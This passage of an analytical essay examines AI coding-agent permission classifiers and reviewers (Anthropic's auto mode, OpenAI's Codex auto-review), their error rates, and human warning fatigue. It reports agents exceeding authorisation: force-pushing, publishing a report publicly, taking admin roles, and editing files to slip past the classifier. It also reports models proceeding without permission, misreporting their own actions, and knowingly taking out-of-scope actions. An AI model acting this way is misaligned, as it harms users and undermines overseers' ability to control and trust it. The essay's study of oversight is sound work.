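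Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning "only my computer" and 0.3 to "my computer and the server". Deleting the old local branches is authorised on both readings, so the probability that the user has authorised it is 1. The probability is 0.3 for deleting the old branches on the server, because that is authorised only on the second reading.

A task can also appear to gain authority when one agent passes it to another, because the second agent receives the instruction as if it were a message from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

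According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Tang and colleagues similarly treat permission as a limit on the agent's options that no estimate of the user's wishes can override.

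### Verdicts and counts

Neither stage gives an operator a number to compare with a threshold. The first-stage model assigns a probability to the word "yes", and Anthropic could test whether that probability matches how often "yes" is correct, but the published design uses only the word.

When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of evading the block. A person normally isn't involved, but Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

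Escalation therefore depends on how many blocks have accumulated, not on how doubtful or dangerous the current action is. Even if the classifier is almost undecided about a deletion, it either allows or blocks it, and the user hears nothing unless the agent chooses to ask her. If an agent tries up to three versions of an unauthorised action, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one gets through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to treat similar versions alike.

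### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% is 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval is approximate because Anthropic may have averaged several runs, as the first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52.

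The test may also overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input, so new cases could be harder to classify.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how harmful an unauthorised action would be. If one call in 1,000 is overreach, then over 10,000 calls the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more unauthorised action. That is a very good trade if the unauthorised action is 10 times as harmful as a needless block, but a poor one if it is 990 times as harmful, as with the erased results on the cluster.

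### Consent taken from the wrong words

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes awaiting review), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The classifier classifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's remark as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

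A confidence score could be well calibrated across all actions and still be much too high whenever the conversation contains something that resembles an approval. A developer would have to test those sessions separately, as with deletions and payments.

Models can do much better when the permission is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* kept the action in each test scenario the same and changed only the evidence of permission, for example from an active grant to a withdrawn one. Two of the eight permission checks judged all 160 test cases correctly. The other six made mistakes, and one that screens only for harmful content let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The two perfect results suggest that the difficulty lies more in vague consent than in reasoning about permission, although the models and cases differ from Anthropic's.

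The same researchers also tried requiring a second model to agree before an action could go ahead. On a separate set of 1,215 requests, this blocked the only request the first model had wrongly approved, but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed.

### When the request leaves the scope open

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the exact targets, the extent of the changes or the risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% interval 74% to 87%), partly because 37% of all the actions were edits to project files, which bypass its classifier. When the agent lacked the usual command for a clean-up, it often edited a file to get the same effect.

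The classifier did little better on the 160 actions that it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions (a miss rate of 70.3%) and 31.9% of the authorised ones (the false alarm rate), so its verdicts gave practically no information about whether these actions were authorised.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which differ from everyday traffic. But ambiguous requests are also where a designer would most want a measure of the agent's confidence about the user's intent.

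Sometimes the classifier lacks the necessary facts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another a different configuration file makes it delete the source code. A check that reads only the request and the command has to give the same verdict for both projects. Anthropic has since given its classifier some of this information. The classifier's input now includes which changes are at risk when a command could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public when the agent is about to upload code.

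Wu and colleagues built a research prototype, Caper, that runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and then has a second model review what happened. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed files, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. The second model also outputs a confidence score, such as 0.98 for blocking a script that read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers, but Caper acts only on the verdict. Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a sent email.

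### Auto mode compared with manual approval

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison based on real sessions from May and June. The company's safety monitoring had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

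Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic reports a lower rate with auto mode at every severity level it tested.

The second scale is the closest thing to a graded measure of authorisation in either company's published data. But Anthropic used it only to assess sessions afterwards, and a grade of 7 for explicitness doesn't mean a 70% chance that the user had authorised the action.

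One weakness of the comparison is that users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have approved actions by hand on the tasks where an error could reach severity 7.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them serious. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the serious ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor a margin of error.

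The grader may also make the classifier's typical mistake. If both treat "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, the classifier lets the action through and the grader records it as requested, which would hide some of auto mode's failures. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* also used a model to judge whether agents had overstepped, and reports that such a judge can treat something as within scope when a person reads the permission more narrowly.

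Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify changing the default. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode isn't obviously worse than ordinary manual approval in Claude Code, but it can't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, but it is mainly evidence about people's attention.

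Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public website. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units in which programs run) and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the upload and billing cases, the agent had a plausible idea of the goal but went beyond what the user had authorised.

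Counting blocks is less informative. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 25 harmless calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one block, so the figure could arise without any overreach.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published data cover only Claude Code, where much of the work is reversible and version control keeps old copies. Anthropic still recommends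 that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It requests approval to do anything outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent reviews these requests so that the user doesn't have to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval, and with manual approval the user would have had to decide each one. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

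According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. In the cluster example, it could discover that "my job" could mean any of three jobs, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. This access also makes it more vulnerable to misleading explanations from the agent and to text planted in files.

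OpenAI treats authorisation as a matter of degree. Its account of its own use of Codex says the reviewer may approve a high-risk action if there is a "sufficient level of user authorization" (OpenAI, 2026). *Add guardian approval MVP* describes an early version that approved a request only if its risk score, which measured danger rather than confidence about what the user wanted, was below 80. By April the reviewer reported risk, authorisation, outcome and reasons in separate fields, according to the commentator Vaughan (2026) in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*.

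A later article by Vaughan (2026), in *RADAR at Meta*, proposes that the reviewer also output a confidence score. Codex would approve actions above 0.9, escalate those between 0.7 and 0.9 and block the rest. This would send doubtful cases to a person, but the cutoffs don't vary with an action's stakes, and they depend on the score being calibrated.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. The 9.7% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI constructed its cases while Anthropic took them from real sessions. The approval rate is measured against users' decisions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand. The reviewer may therefore have been right to reject some of the remaining 0.9%.

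Codex also escalates by counting rejections, interrupting the agent after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews within one turn of the conversation. The user can then select a rejected action from a list and approve it. Her approval covers only that exact action for a single retry, and the reviewer may still refuse if the policy forbids it. This avoids the mistake that Anthropic found, because nobody has to infer what the user has agreed to from a loose remark or from her approval of something similar.

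### How often deployed agents ask

An agent can prevent some of these errors by asking for clarification before it proposes anything. Anthropic published data on this in February 2026. The data covered 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to captions reprinted by MarketNews. The software vendor Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

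Most of these stops had little to do with unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the reasons Anthropic found: in 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. If those shares also hold for the most complex goals, the agent asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns. Nobody knows how many equally vague requests it didn't question, so the data can't show whether it asks at the right times. Matsnev could test that in his experiments only because he had removed the details himself.

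People's interventions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, reports that the average number of interventions per session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports some form of human oversight for 87% of tool calls in simple tasks on Anthropic's API, but only 67% in complex ones. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Fewer interruptions may mean that the agent understands its users better or that they are paying less attention.

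### An agent that goes ahead anyway

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the standard for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

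Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against respect for limits. An agent that tries to overcome every obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission. The reports give no figures for how often this happened.

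The model also sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such misreporting would make users' corrections a less reliable check on an agent's confidence about what they want, because users can't correct actions they don't know about.

A better estimate of the user's wishes wouldn't necessarily have kept such an agent within its limits. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model had already recognised the limit in those cases, so only a check it couldn't overrule would have stopped it.

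## Studies of the people who are asked

An agent that asks before acting prevents a mistake only if the person's answer depends on whether the agent is right. The decision rule therefore needs an estimate of how often people notice a bad request.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

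The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore caught 137 and missed 110. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

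The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose. Research on browser warnings suggests that the setting affects how people respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. On the other hand, Anthropic's testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew somebody was watching.

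The experiment also covers only one kind of mistake, a clearly dangerous command, which a tester could recognise without thinking about what she had asked for. On the cluster, a command to delete train-7b looks as ordinary as one to delete train-7, so the user would notice the mistake only by comparing the name with the job she had in mind. But she knows which job she meant, and the testers had no such personal knowledge to help them. Her chance of catching a misreading could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

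Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught just as many dangerous ones. It also doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

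Anthropic was testing its own product, as it was in its comparison of real sessions. These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the ranking for obviously dangerous commands, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide. But they make the 13.6% a poor estimate of how well people review requests in their own work.

### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click without reading, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

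Neither figure measures how well people review what an agent proposes. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 30 of them unwanted, and the user rejects exactly those 30, her approval rate is 97% and she has made no mistakes. If it proposes 1,000 plans, 500 of them bad, and she rejects 39% at random, she approves about 305 of the bad plans, and her decisions give no information about which plans were good.

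Plans also give people more to object to. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user dislikes each with a probability of 3%, the chance that she dislikes at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39.$$

She would then reject 39% of plans even though she reviews each choice the same way she reviews a single action. A user also loses little by rejecting a plan, because the work has not begun, and she may reject it just to add an idea of her own. To find out whether people review plans better than single actions, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

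There is still a good argument for showing people plans. A plan such as "cancel train-7 and keep its results" shows how the agent interpreted the request, so the user can compare that with what she wants. A single command may not show this, especially to someone who doesn't know the command.

People who find the questions tiresome can also switch them off, so an agent that asks too often may lose the chance to ask at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

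### Warning fatigue

The independent evidence on attention comes mostly from studies of security warnings. Psychologists use the term *habituation* when a person responds less to something after encountering it repeatedly. For warnings, people often call this warning fatigue.

Akhawe and Felt recorded people's responses to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the website.

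| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings about harmful and fake sites, and nearly all of those warnings were correct. They overrode more of the warnings about a site's identity, which are often false alarms because a badly configured server can trigger them. Clicking through such a warning can be sensible, so a high click-through rate doesn't prove inattention, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't.

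In Chrome, people clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common identity error, which made up 56% of these warnings. They clicked through 57.4% of warnings for expired certificates, which made up 17.6%. They also decided faster on the most common error, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue. Expired certificates may also surprise people more, because they often appear on sites that used to work.

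Making people click again did little to change their minds, as about 85% of those who opened Firefox's last confirmation box went ahead. Few people looked for details. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. Chrome named the type of error in the main text, and people's responses differed by type. Firefox named it only in a later box, where the type made little difference. An agent asking to delete a job should therefore name the job in the question itself and say that its results will be lost.

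Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against such sites. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the operating system is only a rough indicator of skill.

A three-week experiment shows the decline in the same people over time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had 102 students download and rate three phone apps every weekday from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

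The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those for whom the warning's appearance kept changing. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so the rate can fall even when warnings are infrequent. Habituation may not be the only cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false.

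The starting rate of 87% also shows that people can catch most bad requests when they know exactly what to look for. Anthropic's testers had no list of what to look for, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the missing list alone.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) report an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent notification unrelated to security carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. They paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position, because the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as the routine ones.

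This suggests making the question about an irreversible action look different from other questions. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of drawing people's eyes to the most important text in a dialog, some of which briefly blocked the dangerous option. Vance and colleagues, who review this work, report that only 14% of users immediately noticed that a dialog's text had changed after they had answered it many times in quick succession. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how often people saw the dialog, and showing it more often cut the share who noticed a change to a third.

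The other remedy is to ask less often. *PrivWeb*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), describes an add-on for agents that browse the web. It pauses the agent to ask the user only when highly sensitive data is involved, and otherwise shows a panel that the user can ignore. In a study with 14 people, the add-on reduced perceived privacy risk without increasing mental effort, but the reported results don't include whether people caught more mistakes.

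### The threshold when people miss mistakes

The original threshold assumed that a user always corrects a wrong reading. Suppose instead that she notices one with probability $d$ and otherwise approves it, and that she always approves a right one. Each wrong reading that she misses costs $V + L$ compared with doing what she wanted, so asking is worth

$$V - c - (1-p)(1-d)(V+L).$$

Acting at once is worth $V - (1-p)(V+L)$. The difference between the two is $(1-p)\,d\,(V+L) - c$, so acting is better than asking when

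$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{d(V+L)}.$$

If $d = 1$, this is the original threshold. In the example of the cancellation that erases results, let $V = 10$, $L = 990$ and $c = 1$, and suppose the agent's calibrated confidence in its reading is 0.98. Acting is worth −10 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking would be worth 9 if the user's answer were perfectly reliable, but with $d = 0.136$ it is worth about −8.3. The value would still be about −8.3 if the user's rejection only stopped the agent and did not tell it which job she meant.

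The catch rates in this table, including 0.136, are borrowed from other settings for illustration. The value of 0.136 is the share of planted commands that testers rejected, and nobody has shown that users catch the same share of misread requests.

| Source of the catch rate | $d$ | Value of asking at $p = 0.98$ | Acting beats asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly reliable user | 1 | 9 | 0.999 |
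| Students at the start | 0.87 | 6.4 | 0.999 |
| Students after three weeks, changing design | 0.76 | 4.2 | 0.999 |
| Students after three weeks, fixed design | 0.55 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | −7.6 | 0.994 |
| All testers | 0.136 | −8.3 | 0.993 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | −10 | 0.980 |

In this example, asking is better than doing nothing only if the user catches more than 55% of wrong readings. At the testers' later catch rate of 5%, asking first is exactly as good as acting without asking, because its small benefit only offsets its drawback.

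The threshold in the last column falls as people become less attentive, but only because asking gets worse. Acting is no safer and still loses on average below a confidence of 0.99. With $d = 0.136$, asking is the best of the three options only when confidence is between about 0.990 and 0.993. Below that range, the agent should leave the job alone or do something reversible, such as pausing it.

Each routine question the agent asks can also lower the catch rate for later questions. If the rate drops from 17% to 5% over a session, the benefit of an important question, before subtracting $c$, drops from 3.4 to 1. A designer who counts only the seconds it takes to answer a question therefore sets $c$ too low.

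### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people tire of questions, a system could learn to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for permission to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant considered 20 requests, such as booking a trip, and decided for each piece of data whether the assistant should always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. In 5 of the requests, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

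The predictor combines a language model with collaborative filtering, a method shops use to recommend products. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choice from the choices of people who made similar decisions before. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the most reliable of these predictions, some of the person's earlier decisions, and a description of her that includes her age group and attitude to privacy. It then makes the final prediction and gives its confidence.

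The predictor was right on 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. Always predicting "share" would have been right on 69.3%. Without any earlier decisions by the person, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than that simple rule. With a history of one to four requests, it was 77.7%. With the full history, the predictor would still have shared data in 15.2% of the cases in which the person had said never to.

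Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence threshold. When the predictor decided only cases where its stated confidence was at least 0.91, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. Those cases were 25.9% of the total. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide 259 itself, get about 15 of them wrong, and ask the user about the other 741.

The language model's own confidence was less useful than collaborative filtering, which compares the user with other people. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, the model alone covered 18.8% of cases and was right in 89.9% of them, so it was slightly overconfident even in these cases. Collaborative filtering alone covered 27.3% of cases and was right in 95.8% of them. It was more accurate and covered more cases than the two methods combined, but it cannot handle kinds of data it has not seen before.

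These figures probably overstate how well the predictor works, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on answers of "always" and "never". For data that a task needed, participants gave such lasting answers only about 45% of the time on average. Their other answers applied to a single occasion and are likely to be harder to predict. If a system also left all of those decisions to the user, it would settle only about 12% of requests by itself.

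Accuracy was also lowest for some of the most sensitive data. The predictor was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. In most of its errors on payment details, the predictor refused something the person would have allowed. That is the safer mistake, but a user would still have to correct it.

Even a perfect prediction of people's permission choices would not establish what they want. A system that predicted the answers of Anthropic's testers without error would have approved the dangerous command in 86% of sessions. Wu and colleagues found that participants agreed to share an unnecessary piece of data about 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, but about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. A predictor trained on such choices learns people's misunderstandings of the task along with their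 preferences.

Predicting whether a user will grant a permission is also a narrower task than interpreting what she has asked for. A system may correctly predict that a traveller will give a booking service her passport number without knowing which flight she wants. A predicted yes is not consent, because the traveller has not seen the request for her number. She might have answered differently this time, particularly if the agent had recently made a mistake. When the imaginary assistant asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.
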